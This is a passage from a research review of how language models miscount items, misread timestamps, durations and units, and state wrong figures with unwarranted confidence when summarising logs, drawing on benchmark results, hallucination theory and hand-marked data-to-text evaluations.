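Sandlund also trained a small open model to split a document among copies of itself, each handling at most 8,000 tokens. At 320,000 tokens it scored 47, about the same as GPT-5.4. Its score on counting questions fell only from 45 at 10,000 tokens to 40 at 320,000. Splitting the input removed most of the decline but did not make the counts reliable, because the model still made mistakes within the pieces and in merging them.

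In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi (2026) found that input length hardly affected scores on one task. He asked three Claude models for the most or least common label in Oolong inputs, then cut each input to a quarter of its length and recomputed the correct answer from the remaining items. Scores changed by −4.5 to +2.7 points over 110 questions per model, and no change was statistically significant. However, naming the most common label takes only a rough sense of proportion, and an output limit of 128 tokens left little room for listing items even in the shortened inputs. A summary may therefore be right that most runs succeeded but give the wrong number of failures.

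### Counting items in a plain list

In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), Dai and Fan tested only the ability to count. They gave 205 models a string of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas in between, and asked how many there were. They increased the length step by step and recorded the length up to which each model gave the exact count more than half the time. The median was 50 items and the maximum was 627. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and its Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89.

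Beyond that point, accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a range one tenth as large as the highest count the model could manage, or about five items for a model that could count to 50. If each item carried the same independent risk of a slip, as in the step-failure formula, that model's accuracy would take from about 16 items to about 116 to fall as far, so independent slips cannot explain what Dai and Fan saw. Many of the wrong answers were round numbers, and others were off by exactly 100. Past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 wrong answers. A summary that reported 212 requests instead of 312 would look entirely ordinary.

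In the 77 models that allow reasoning to be switched on and off, the median gain from reasoning was zero, although the typical model wrote 224 times as many tokens with it on. Shan and colleagues found large gains from reasoning, but their records differed from one another. When all items are identical, a model cannot tie a note such as "40 so far" to a particular item. Dai and Fan confirmed that three of the models could handle much longer tasks if the running value had a name and could be written down. The rows of a log differ at least in their timestamps, so the median of 50 should not be read as a limit on log rows.

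Two of their other findings may apply more directly to log summaries. One leading model counted 89 items separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§), so a log's layout could affect the count. Claude Sonnet 5 could count a third fewer items when it also had to follow a chain of references. This may matter for free-form summaries, which usually give several figures at once, whereas nearly all benchmarks ask for one. However, the evidence that a second task interferes with counting is thin, because most of the other second tasks had little effect.

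Models make far fewer counting errors on short lists. *The Position Curse*, a 2026 study of how models locate items in a list, reports that the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 counted sequences of up to 20 items correctly 96% of the time and the 9-billion version always did. The models Shan and colleagues tested usually failed at 20 records without reasoning, but those records were scattered through essays. The items in a sequence are consecutive, like the rows of a log.

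Models also miscount in different ways. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious et al., 2026) tested seven open models on identical prompts containing bracketed lists. Qwen and the larger Gemma model often gave a nearby even number when the true count was odd, OLMo favoured a few mid-sized numbers, and Llama tended to count too low. No single correction, such as raising every count slightly, would therefore work for all these models. Lists that the tokeniser split into more pieces were no harder to count.

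Models generally make more errors on larger counts, even in puzzles without long inputs. In *HyperLogic* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese logic problems, GLM-5.3 made errors 2.3 times as often when the answer was a count above 12 or a list of more than six cases. The ratio was 1.4 for Grok 4.6, and there was almost no difference for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Counting events in video

Jia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *4DMemory*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, on 5,214 questions about 887 hours of video. GPT-5.6 correctly answered all 64 questions about the order in which things first appeared in a television series, but only 1 of 16 that compared counts between the two halves of a period and 1 of 17 about how often a trend changed direction.

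The details weaken this contrast considerably. Six of the other models answered 12 of the same 16 comparisons correctly. Qwen3.8-Flash, like GPT-5.6, did well on first appearances but badly on these comparisons, with none of the 16 correct. Most of the models did not share this weakness, however, and 16 questions is a small sample. A separate program, rather than the models, tracked the people in each clip and supplied the numbers, and an answer earned credit only if the model had also called the required tools successfully. GPT-5.6 may have failed at the arithmetic or at using the tools, and Jia and colleagues point out that their scores cannot distinguish the two.

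Stronger evidence comes from a larger set of 372 questions about separate web videos, in which models had to count something across two to four clips. The best model, Muse Spark 1.1, got 177 right, or 48%. GPT-5.6 got 44% of these questions right, compared with 72% of the 1,374 questions about the order of events. All 13 models did worse on counting than on ordering.

Even this set only loosely resembles a log. The models searched written notes on short video segments for relevant passages. If a note omits an event, or two notes describe the same one, the count can be wrong even if the model adds correctly. Questions about the dialogue of a single television episode avoided much of this problem, because a tool could supply exact counts of lines and speakers. Twelve of the 13 models scored at least 98% on these questions.

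### Tables and databases

*Large Language Model-Enhanced Relational Operators* (2026) used a table of sports players, the closest data to a log among these tests. One task asked GPT-5 to select the players born after the fall of the Berlin Wall, and another asked it to determine each player's zodiac sign from the date of birth. Simple rules give the correct answers to both. When GPT-5 received the rows one at a time, it selected the players without error until the run hit a time limit. When it received the whole table at once, quality fell quickly, and the method failed between 2,000 and 10,000 rows, with the input still far below the model's 400,000-token limit. Results stayed good with fewer than 100 rows per request, or about 2,000 tokens.

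The task was only to select rows, but counting failed jobs depends on the same selection. Many real logs exceed the threshold of 100 rows within minutes, though that threshold comes from one model and one table and might be lower for rows with more columns.

Accuracy declines similarly on questions that draw on several documents. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), the open model Qwen3-235B was given 128,000 tokens of documents and scored 92.3% on questions answerable from a single document, but 75.5% on questions that required aggregation across documents. Another Qwen model's aggregation score fell from 92.6% at 32,000 tokens to 59.6% at 200,000. The study recommends splitting each aggregation question into separate lookups, one per document.

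Two other benchmarks get their correct answers from database queries, so nobody has to count by hand. *Holistic Reasoning with Long-Context LMs* (2024) turns database rows into sentences and asks questions that a query can answer exactly. It varies the length of the text, the share of relevant rows and their position. *SciTrek* (2025) gives the model the full text of many scientific articles, up to a million tokens, and asks about facts such as the number of authors or the number of words in a title. The correct answers come from querying a table of those facts.

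The same procedure would work for an event log and would be simpler, because the log is already a table. A tester could run a query for the number of failed jobs, give the model the raw rows and ask it for the same number, then compare the two figures. To test a free-form summary, the tester would also have to write a query for each figure in it afterwards, because the figures aren't known until the model has written the summary.

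## Controlled tests of dates, durations and units

A summary can have every count right and still be wrong about time. Suppose a log gives start and end times in milliseconds, and a model writes that the server was busy for 116.5 minutes and that run 4 went over a 30-minute limit. To get both claims right, the model has to subtract timestamps, work out which runs overlapped, convert milliseconds to minutes, and compare run 4's duration with the limit. A model may get one of these steps right and another wrong, and researchers have mostly tested them separately.

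### Subtracting two timestamps

Most current models can work out how much time has passed when asked. *Before You Continue* (2026) tested 13 models on conversations about everyday tasks with time limits, such as taking medication or letting a sealant dry. In 234 of the tests, the last message asked directly how much time had passed or remained. The models got 2,811 of 3,042 answers right (92.4%), and ten models scored above 95%. The weakest were two small, older models, Claude Haiku 4.5 (73%) and GPT-4o mini (52%).

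The marking was fairly generous. An answer counted as correct if it was within two minutes or 5% of the true duration, whichever was larger. The example log spans 39 hours, so the tolerance would be almost two hours, and an answer of 38.5 hours, which leaves out the last run, would have passed. The conversations also contained only a few relevant times. In a second set with up to 21 messages each, accuracy fell to 85%. Oolong's timeline questions, which involve hundreds of dated items, are closer to a real log.

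Older models needed to work step by step to do date arithmetic reliably, even in whole years. *ChronoSense* (Islakoglu and Kalo, 2025) tested seven models of the GPT-4o generation with true-or-false questions, such as whether an event that first occurred in 1909 and recurs every 12 years occurred again in 1921. GPT-4o got 55% of the date arithmetic right, barely better than guessing. With "Let's think step by step" added to the prompt, it got 99%. These results are outdated now that many models have a reasoning mode, but the problem might return in a product that switches reasoning off to save money.

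### Time zones and clock changes

Subtracting clock times gives the wrong duration if the clocks changed in between. In New York, clocks skipped from 2:00 to 3:00 on 8 March 2026, so a job that started at 1:50 and ended at 3:10 took 20 minutes, not 80. On 1 November the hour from 1:00 to 2:00 occurred twice, so a job that ran from 1:10 to 1:40 that night may have taken 30 minutes or 90. It is impossible to tell which from a log without time-zone offsets.

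*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tests such cases, along with time zones that differ by fractions of an hour, the date line and week numbers. GPT-5 Pro wrote 500 realistic questions, and three people checked them. GPT-5-nano answered 73% correctly, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 58%, and four small open models between 10% and 28%. (A fifth open model mostly repeated the question.)

The open models' scores partly reflect formatting, because only exact matches counted as correct. Qwen-2.5-7B gave an answer in a valid format only 29% of the time. Formatting explains few of GPT-5-nano's errors, since 96% of its answers were in a valid format. All seven models were small or cheap and had only 128 tokens for each answer, so larger models with more tokens to work through each question would probably do better. After extra training on 60,000 generated examples, Llama-3.1-8B scored 87% on new questions from the same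 generator but only 40% on the realistic ones.

Time zones can also change a count. The example log is in UTC, and three of its runs started on 3 March. In New York, which is five hours behind, run 2 started at 19:00 on 2 March, so only two runs started on 3 March, though every duration stays the same. *Before You Continue* includes one scenario with a change of time zone, and nine of the 13 models gave the right elapsed time in it. Dates may also be hard for models partly because of how tokenisers split them. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* examines this, and its questions include time-zone conversion.

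Ordinary software can be programmed to reject ambiguous or invalid times. For example, *ev-flow* (2026), which generates artificial charging data for electric cars, stores all times in UTC and stops with an error if a user enters a local time that occurs twice or not at all.

### Order and overlap

To calculate busy time, a model must know which events overlap and for how long. For two events with starts $s_1, s_2$ and ends $e_1, e_2$, the overlap is

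$$\max\bigl(0,\ \min(e_1, e_2) - \max(s_1, s_2)\bigr)$$

Subtracting each pair's overlap from the summed duration gives the correct busy time for the example log, where no more than two runs coincide, but not for logs where three or more do. Three jobs that all run during the same 10 minutes have a summed duration of 30 minutes and three pairwise overlaps of 10 minutes each. Subtracting these overlaps gives a busy time of zero instead of 10 minutes, so a program has to merge the intervals.

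Two time intervals can be related in 13 ways, such as one coming before, overlapping or containing the other. Islakoglu and Kalo gave models the start and end years of two historical events and asked whether a stated relation held. GPT-4o was right 87% of the time, and 95% when given three worked examples. It did worst on "equals" (69%), which requires both the start and end years to match.

GPT-4o's score fell from 87% to 78% when the events' names were replaced with "Event A" and "Event B". The model may have used what it had learned in training about events such as the Second World War, which would not help with job 4711 in a server log. Step-by-step working, which improved the arithmetic, lowered GPT-4o's score on relations between events to 65%, although a limit of 512 tokens may have cut off some correct answers. The questions also did not cover the length of an overlap, which is needed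 to calculate busy time.

Models of the same period did better on chains of day offsets. A typical question in Zhan, Wang and colleagues' *SCoRE* (2025) puts a student's class on Monday, a meeting two days after it and a cleaning day one day after that, then asks what happens four days later. OpenAI's o1-mini correctly answered 88% of the questions about time in Chinese and 86% in English, above the average for human participants. GPT-4o, which has no reasoning mode, scored 66% in Chinese and 70% in English.

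A log does not always establish the order of events. *SoK* (2026), a review of intrusion detection, points out that timestamps guarantee the order of two events only if they differ by more than the combined clock errors. If two servers' clocks may each be wrong by up to three seconds, events logged five seconds apart, one on each server, could have happened in either order. The log would then not support a summary stating that one caused the other.

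### Whether models use the timestamps

A model can also put events in the right order without reading their times. In *Put the World Back*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of plays from a basketball game with one play missing, plus a table of scores with the gap marked, and asked which of four plays belonged there. GLM-5.3-Flash got 97% right. Deleting every timestamp lowered this only to 95%, since the order of the rows and the change in score were enough to identify the missing play. When the researchers gave the plays times from other rows, accuracy fell to 87%, and the model detected the mismatch in only 1% of runs.

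Their second task listed news events in random order, which removed the shortcut. The same model's accuracy fell from 52% to 12% without timestamps and to 32% with wrong timestamps, which it detected in about a third of its runs. Rows in a log, like the plays, are usually in time order. A model may therefore summarise a normal log correctly but fail to flag an export whose time column has shifted by one row.

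*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models have any sense of time passing, which is different from being able to read a timestamp. Six open models were shown 300 pairs of chatbot replies and asked which reply had taken longer to generate. With no times given, the models were right in 67% to 92% of cases. They could do this by comparing lengths, because a longer reply takes longer to write at a constant speed.

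The researchers then added timestamps that contradicted the lengths. Qwen-2.5-7B chose the reply with the longer recorded time in only 27% of cases, compared with 99% for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. Also stating the number of tokens reduced the much larger Llama-3.3-70B's score from 74% to 40%. The models' apparent sense of time is therefore largely an estimate from the amount of text, and in weaker models it can override a recorded time. That estimate is no use for an event log, where a job with a long error message may have failed within a second.

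### Converting units

In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) restated lengths and volumes in smaller units and asked for the answer in the original unit. Four of five open systems (two of them versions of the same model) were right at least 97% of the time. The fifth, Mistral Small 4, scored 69.9%, although it solved 98% of the same problems when they needed no conversion. Of its 301 wrong answers, 265 were off by an exact power of ten. When asked for the total length in metres of 11 boards of 330 centimetres each, the model correctly calculated 3,630 centimetres but answered "3630 meters".

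Time is probably harder to convert than length. Metric units differ by powers of ten, but converting milliseconds to days takes factors of 1,000, 60, 60 and 24. However, models have presumably seen many more conversions of minutes than of millilitres, so their error rates are difficult to predict from these results.

Finding the longest event can also require a conversion if the log mixes units. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters which of two lengths or masses was larger. Accuracy was high for quantities far apart and dropped sharply for close ones, such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. In a detailed analysis of one of these models, two rough cues (which number is larger and which unit is larger) predicted its choices better than the exact difference did. These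 cues would also conflict for durations of 90,000 ms and 1.6 minutes, the second of which is six seconds longer.

A model can also lose track of units in its own working. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the beginning of a solution to a school maths problem and let them finish it. In one version, the researchers had converted an intermediate result into another unit. For example, one problem asks how many hours a man jogs in total if he jogs for 30 minutes on each of eight days. The original working gives the total as 240 minutes, and the altered working correctly converts this to 14,400 seconds.

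Average accuracy fell from 94.8% to 86.2% when a problem's working included a correct unit conversion. Ministral 3B lost 33 points, GPT-4o mini 20, GPT-5.2 eight and Claude Sonnet 4.5 two. In one problem, the working gave 10,800 seconds instead of 180 minutes. GPT-4o mini continued in seconds and answered 9,600 seconds, although the question was about minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed back to minutes. Including a wrong sum instead lowered accuracy by 18 points on average, about twice as much, with most of the loss in small models. GPT-5.2 lost about as much from the correct conversion as from the wrong sum. There were only 100 problems of each kind, and some questions did not specify a unit, so a correct answer in seconds may have counted as wrong.

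### Scales that the log does not state

A Unix timestamp is the number of seconds since the start of 1970, as *Extracting Explainable Dates From Medical Images By Reverse-Engineering UNIX Timestamps* (2025) explains, but many programs record milliseconds instead. *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback* (2025) includes a coding question in which someone passes 1640995200000, which is midnight UTC on 1 January 2022 in milliseconds, to a Python function that expects seconds. Read as seconds, the number gives a date some 52,000 years after 1970, and the function fails because Python's dates end with the year 9999. The opposite mistake is harder to notice because 1640995200 read as milliseconds gives a valid date, 19 January 1970. There seems to be no controlled test of how often language models make either mistake when reading a log.

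The interval between sensor readings can be just as unclear. One task in *CaTS-Bench* (2025) gives a start time of 22:00 and 62 hourly values, and asks for the value at 15:00 the next day. That is 17 hours later, so the answer is the 18th value, 17.71. An off-by-one error would give 17.98, which is among the four options. If the readings were half-hourly, the answer would be the 35th value, 18.03. If the interval were not stated, a reader could not tell from the values alone whether the list covered 61 minutes or 61 hours.

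Direct evidence on unstated intervals also seems to be missing. *ARFBench* (2026), a benchmark about software incidents, sorted 50 wrong answers by cause and attributed 48% to misreading the data. This category includes invented time ranges, anomalies placed at the wrong time and other mistakes, so it gives no rate for time errors alone.

Models seldom ask about an unclear unit or interval before calculating, even when they can run code. In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered tables so that they no longer supported an answer to the question, then scored eight models from 0 to 100% on whether they declined to answer or asked for clarification. The average score was 16% when information was missing but only 0.5% when the table contradicted itself or gave two different columns the same name. A log with two "duration" columns, one in seconds and the other in milliseconds, would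 fall into the second group.

### What a plausibility check would stop

The longest run in the example log took 2,700,000 milliseconds, or 45 minutes. Reading the milliseconds as seconds turns this into a month:

$$ \frac{2{,}700{,}000}{60 \times 60 \times 24} = 31.25 \text{ days}$$

A log that spans 39 hours cannot contain a run of 31 days, but a check that rejects any run longer than the time span can miss this error. The log gives starts and durations, not ends, so a program that misreads the durations will also calculate a time span of more than a month. The check needs a limit that does not depend on the durations, such as the log's export time. Suppose this was 15:00 UTC on 4 March, and the check rejects any finished run that would have ended later.

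| Wrong statement | Cause | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| "Run 4 took 31.25 days" | Milliseconds read as seconds | Rejected: it would end on 3 April |
| "Run 3 took 25 hours" (90 seconds) | Milliseconds read as seconds | Accepted: it would end at 09:15 on 4 March |
| "Run 4 took 45 seconds" | Minutes written as seconds | Accepted |
| "Run 6 started at 09:10 UTC" (14:10) | New York time labelled as UTC | Accepted |
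| "The log spans 38.5 hours" | Last run's duration left out | Accepted |

The check catches only one of the five errors. It can catch a duration that is far too long, but one that is too short always passes. Comparing the 45 seconds with the shortest run would reveal the error, unless the model had made every duration 60 times too small. The clock-change error of 80 minutes instead of 20 would also pass. Knowledge of the subject can tighten the limits, for example by ruling out sawn boards 330 metres long, but a server job can reasonably take either 45 seconds or 45 minutes.

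### Using a correct duration

*Before You Continue* also tested whether models apply a duration they can calculate. In one conversation, a patient is having a tooth extracted under sedation at 11:30, and the assistant has explained that clear fluids are allowed only until two hours before. At 10:05 the patient asks whether to drink a bottle of water in gulps or sips. The limit had passed 35 minutes earlier, but Kimi K3 recommended steady sips.

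The researchers compared three versions of such conversations:

- Condition A replaces the last message with a direct question about the elapsed or remaining time.
- Condition B keeps the ordinary request, which does not mention the rule.
- Condition C keeps the same request but adds the current time and the elapsed time to the model's instructions.

If a model succeeds in A and fails in B, it could have calculated the duration in B but did not act on it. It may never have done the calculation, because nobody asked for it. Condition C supplies the duration, so a model that still fails has not connected the duration with the rule.

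The models caught only 30.5% of violations in condition B. GLM-5.2 answered 99.6% of the duration questions correctly but caught 27.8% of the violations. Claude Opus 5 was the only model to catch more than half (84.9%), but it also gave the most false alarms, warning about 7% of permitted actions compared with an average of 2%.

These percentages come from different sets of conversations, so the researchers also wrote 33 scenarios and ran each in all three conditions. The model calculated the duration correctly in condition A in 364 of 428 cases, but missed the violation in condition B in 226 of those 364 (62.1%). When condition C supplied the elapsed time, the model caught the violation in 119 of those 226 cases and still missed it in 107. The benefit varied widely between models. The share of violations caught rose from 15% to 82% for GPT-5 mini, but only from 9% to 12% for MiniMax M3.

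In matched conversations, models caught 36.1% of violations when every message had a timestamp, and 18.6% when they received only the time of the earlier event and the current time. Both versions contain enough information to calculate the duration. This is a reason to include a column of durations in a log rather than have the model derive them from timestamps elsewhere.

The researchers chose many of the conversations because they separated strong models from weak ones, so the results do not show how often models fail in ordinary use. Language models also did most of the marking, and a human annotator agreed with them only moderately on the main set (a kappa of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), which makes the exact rates less certain. Neither limitation is likely to explain a gap as large as GLM-5.2's.

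Giving safe advice unprompted also differs from summarising a log, where the request directs attention to the figures. The closest parallel in a summary is a conclusion drawn from the figures. A model might correctly report that run 4 took 45 minutes and then add that every run stayed within the 30-minute limit. Recomputing the duration of run 4 would not catch this error, because the 45 minutes is correct and the claim about the limit is false.

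## Theory and tests of guessing: why a wrong figure comes without a warning

A model that cannot reliably count the failed jobs in a log often writes an exact figure, such as "41 jobs failed", in the same tone as a figure copied from a row. It could instead write "about 40 jobs failed" or leave the number out. To warn the reader, the model would need some internal sign that the figure is doubtful, and training that makes it express the doubt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces both the errors and the missing warnings to how companies train and test models.

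### Errors left by pretraining

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. It does this well if the probability it gives to each possible text is close to how often that text occurs. A program that always printed "I don't know" would make no false statements, but it would be a poor imitation. A good imitation has to include new sentences, and some of these may be false.

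Kalai and colleagues then connect producing true statements with recognising them. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are errors picked at random. The language model serves as the judge: a statement passes if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that

$$\text{error rate} \ \ge\ 2 \times \text{misjudgement rate} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

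where |V| is the number of valid answers and |E| the number of plausible wrong ones. The last term, δ, is the gap between how often the model produces statements that pass and how often such statements occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve just by scaling those probabilities up or down. When both subtracted terms are small, a model that often misjudges statements must also often produce false ones, even if its training text contained no errors.

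Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only from its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. This part of the theory does not apply to logs, because the number of failed jobs can be worked out from the rows, however rare the log is. The nearest equivalent in a log summary is an unsupported figure, such as a processor load that does not appear in the log.

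A model can also get a question wrong when the prompt contains all the information it needs. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and told it to answer only if it knew. The correct answer is 1, but in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word letter by letter and got it right. The researchers attribute part of the difficulty to the fact that models receive the word as tokens, which may be D / EEP / SEE / K, rather than as separate letters.

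Counting the failed jobs in a log is the same sort of task, and the blurred internal counts that Shan and colleagues found are one reason a model might do it poorly. But the inequality only sets a minimum error rate, which can be very low for counts. Suppose 37 of 300 jobs failed, and a model is equally likely to give any number from 34 to 40. It will be wrong six times out of seven (86%). Used as a judge, though, the same model rejects nearly all random wrong numbers between 0 and 300, so its misjudgement rate is only 1%. The inequality then guarantees only that the error rate is at least 1.7%. The theory explains why pretraining leaves some errors, but it can't be used to predict how often a model will miscount a log.

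Kalai and colleagues do not think such errors are inevitable. A program that had a database of answers and a calculator, and printed "I don't know" for anything else, would never make one.

### Tests that reward a guess

After pretraining, companies train their models further, partly to reduce false statements, and judge the results on benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. If a model's answer that 41 jobs failed has a 30% chance of being right, giving that answer earns 0.3 points on average and declining earns none. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

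They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability *p* of being right can then expect to score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points, and the guess about the 41 jobs would lose 1.8 points on average.

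This argument about incentives shows which behaviour earns the highest score, but it does not measure how much of the guessing in real models comes from benchmark grading.

Oolong shows how much grading matters for counts and totals. Its scoring rewards guesses even more than usual scoring does, because a number close to the true count earns partial credit. On a question with two possible labels, a coin toss would earn half a point on average, while declining earns nothing. Bertsch and colleagues found that, on inputs of 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 declined far more often than the older GPT-5, describing the task as impossible or intractable.

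| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions attempted | 83% | 32% |
| Right, as a share of those attempted | 44.5% | 52.8% |
| Right, as a share of all questions | 36.9% | 16.9% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 46.1% | 15.1% |
| Right minus wrong, in points | −9 | +2 |

The last three rows follow from the first two. If the percentages of right answers include partial credit, the true shares of wrong answers are somewhat higher. GPT-5 has clearly higher accuracy, but subtracting a point for each error reverses the ranking.

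Bertsch and colleagues think GPT-5.2 would probably score better if it attempted more questions, which is true under their scoring. Per hundred questions, GPT-5 attempted 51 more than GPT-5.2, and got 20 more right and 31 more wrong. GPT-5 is therefore more useful only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 65% of the benefit from a right one. In a summary that nobody will check against the log, a wrong count probably does more harm than that.

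GPT-5.2 was also poor at choosing which questions to answer. It declined two thirds of them and still got nearly half of the rest wrong.

### Guessing rates in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures how often models guess. Its factual questions cover law, health, software engineering and other fields. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all questions the model did not get right, including those it declined. A rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of all answers are wrong.

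Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the November 2026 rate as 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives much lower rates for Google's models, and the table combines its figures with those from the benchmark's page. Values marked "about" can be calculated from the other two in the same row.

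| Model | Right | Guessing rate | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 70% | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 46 |

As in Oolong, the most accurate model does not have the best net score. Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon tie at 46, although Fable got about 22% of all questions wrong and Argon about 2%. If each error subtracted three points, as it would with a threshold of 0.75, Argon would score about 42 and Fable about 2.

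These questions test whether a model can recall facts from its training, so the rates don't measure how often it miscounts rows in a log. A tendency to answer when unsure might still carry over to reading logs. Shi and colleagues' altered tables are closer to a log, and models given those tables seldom declined or asked for clarification, even when the data could not support an answer.

The rates can change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. The rate rose again with GPT-6.2 Astra. The size of the earlier drop, with so little new knowledge, suggests that guessing depends heavily on training, as Kalai and colleagues argue. Grading has changed less. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on these questions 10% of the weight in its overall index of nine tests,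 and not guessing 5%.

### Whether stated confidence is a warning

A user could ask the model how sure it is of each figure. Voss tested this in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) with 2,000 questions about Wikipedia tables. The five models, all from the GPT-4o period, answered 66% to 76% of the questions correctly, but their average stated confidence ranged from 89% to 99.5%.

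Most of the models were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, so a user could not correct for their overconfidence by subtracting a fixed number of points. Given one right and one wrong answer from GPT-4o, picking the one with the higher stated confidence would find the right one only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. The figure was 81% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and between 52% and 66% for the other three models.

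The models got only 27% to 37% right on a harder set of table questions that included numerical reasoning, although for most models, stated confidence was a somewhat better guide to whether an answer was correct. Asking Gemini "Is your answer correct?" in a second message did not help, because its confidence was higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

A model may express more confidence in an answer when it is presented as the model's own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models rated their confidence in each of the four options in multiple-choice questions. Only one option could be right, so the ratings should have added up to 100%. Depending on the method, they added up to between 198% and 315% when the conversation presented each option as the model's own answer, and to between 135% and 243% when it presented each as the user's. Someone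 who wants a second opinion on a count should probably ask in a new conversation, without mentioning that the model wrote it, though the rating is still likely to be too high.

Giving a range instead of a single number is not necessarily safer. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked models for ranges that should contain the true value 99% of the time. On average, the ranges contained it 65% of the time. The questions called for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities, which is harder in some ways than counting rows, but a summary stating that "between 35 and 45 jobs failed" could still easily be wrong.

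Comparing several answers to the same question works better than asking for a confidence score. Voss gave the models each table in four file formats. Accuracy was above 85% when all four answers agreed and below 40% when fewer than three did. On a smaller set of 500 questions, agreement picked out the right answer from a pair 78% of the time for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's behaviour therefore contained a sign of doubt that its stated confidence did not reflect. The same method would be easy to use on a log, but it would miss consistent mistakes, because a model that always reads milliseconds as seconds will give the same wrong duration in all four formats.

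Kalai and colleagues reproduce a test of GPT-4 that supports the same conclusion. After pretraining, the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers closely matched how often those answers were right. The researchers note that the second stage of training can weaken this match.

They also observe that guesses tend to be specific, such as "September 30" instead of "sometime in autumn". They did not test how readers react, and neither did Voss, but readers of a log summary may take an exact figure as a sign that someone counted.

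### The cost of declining

A low guessing rate doesn't show that a model is useful, because a model can avoid every wrong figure by giving none. On an older version of the AA-Omniscience ranking, Artificial Analysis lists the very small model MiniCPM5-1B with the lowest guessing rate, at 1%. A program that always printed "I don't know" would score 0%. A summary that gave no figures would leave its reader to go through the log by hand.

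A summary doesn't have to be all or nothing, however. Kalai and colleagues count a longer answer as an error if it contains even one false statement, although they suggest that degrees of error would be more natural. Take a summary with five figures, each with an independent 90% chance of being right. The chance that all five are right is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

With a threshold of 0.75, a model that judged the summary as a whole would withhold it, even though each figure would pass easily on its own. It makes more sense to apply the threshold to each figure and omit or qualify only the doubtful ones. "Most jobs succeeded" may be safe to state when an exact count is not, as Arjmandi's results on the most common label suggest.

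This only works if the model can identify doubtful figures, and stated confidence was a poor guide to that in most of the models Voss tested. A model with no better guide might add "about" to every figure, including correct ones copied straight from the log, and the reader would still not know which ones to check. The right threshold also depends on the reader. An engineer with the log open may prefer a doubtful count to none because checking it takes a minute, but a customer billed on the same count may have no way to check it.

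## Reports written from data and marked by hand

A model chooses which figures to put in a summary, so someone has to read the text and check each statement against the data. Researchers have done this with texts such as basketball reports, weather forecasts and captions for health statistics. Writing these texts is closer to summarising a log than answering the single questions in most benchmarks is.

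### Marking basketball reports

*A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (Thomson and Reiter, 2020) describes a slow but thorough method. Three annotators each read 21 basketball reports of about 290 words, which three neural systems had written from box scores (tables of each player's and team's statistics). They marked each mistake and assigned it to a category such as wrong number, wrong name or wrong word. A mistake counted if at least two annotators agreed on it.

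Good annotators were hard to find. Eighteen people took a qualifying test that required finding at least 70% of the known errors in a report. Ten made no effort, four failed, and one passed but took no further work, which left three annotators. Each of them took 20 to 30 minutes to mark a report, and the total cost was about $30 per report.

The annotators found 418 errors, or about 20 per report, including 184 wrong numbers. For 42 of the wrong numbers, one of the annotators had marked nothing, usually because they had missed the error. Each annotator therefore missed up to 14 wrong numbers on average, or about 8%, even though they had the data and were well paid.

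The error count also depends on how annotators correct a sentence. They make as few corrections as possible, so a sentence that credits one player with another's statistics counts as one wrong name, and any figures that are wrong for the player named aren't counted as number errors. This rule doesn't settle cases like "Joel Embiid led the Heat with 30 points", where changing either the team or the player would make the sentence true, so the majority of annotators decides.

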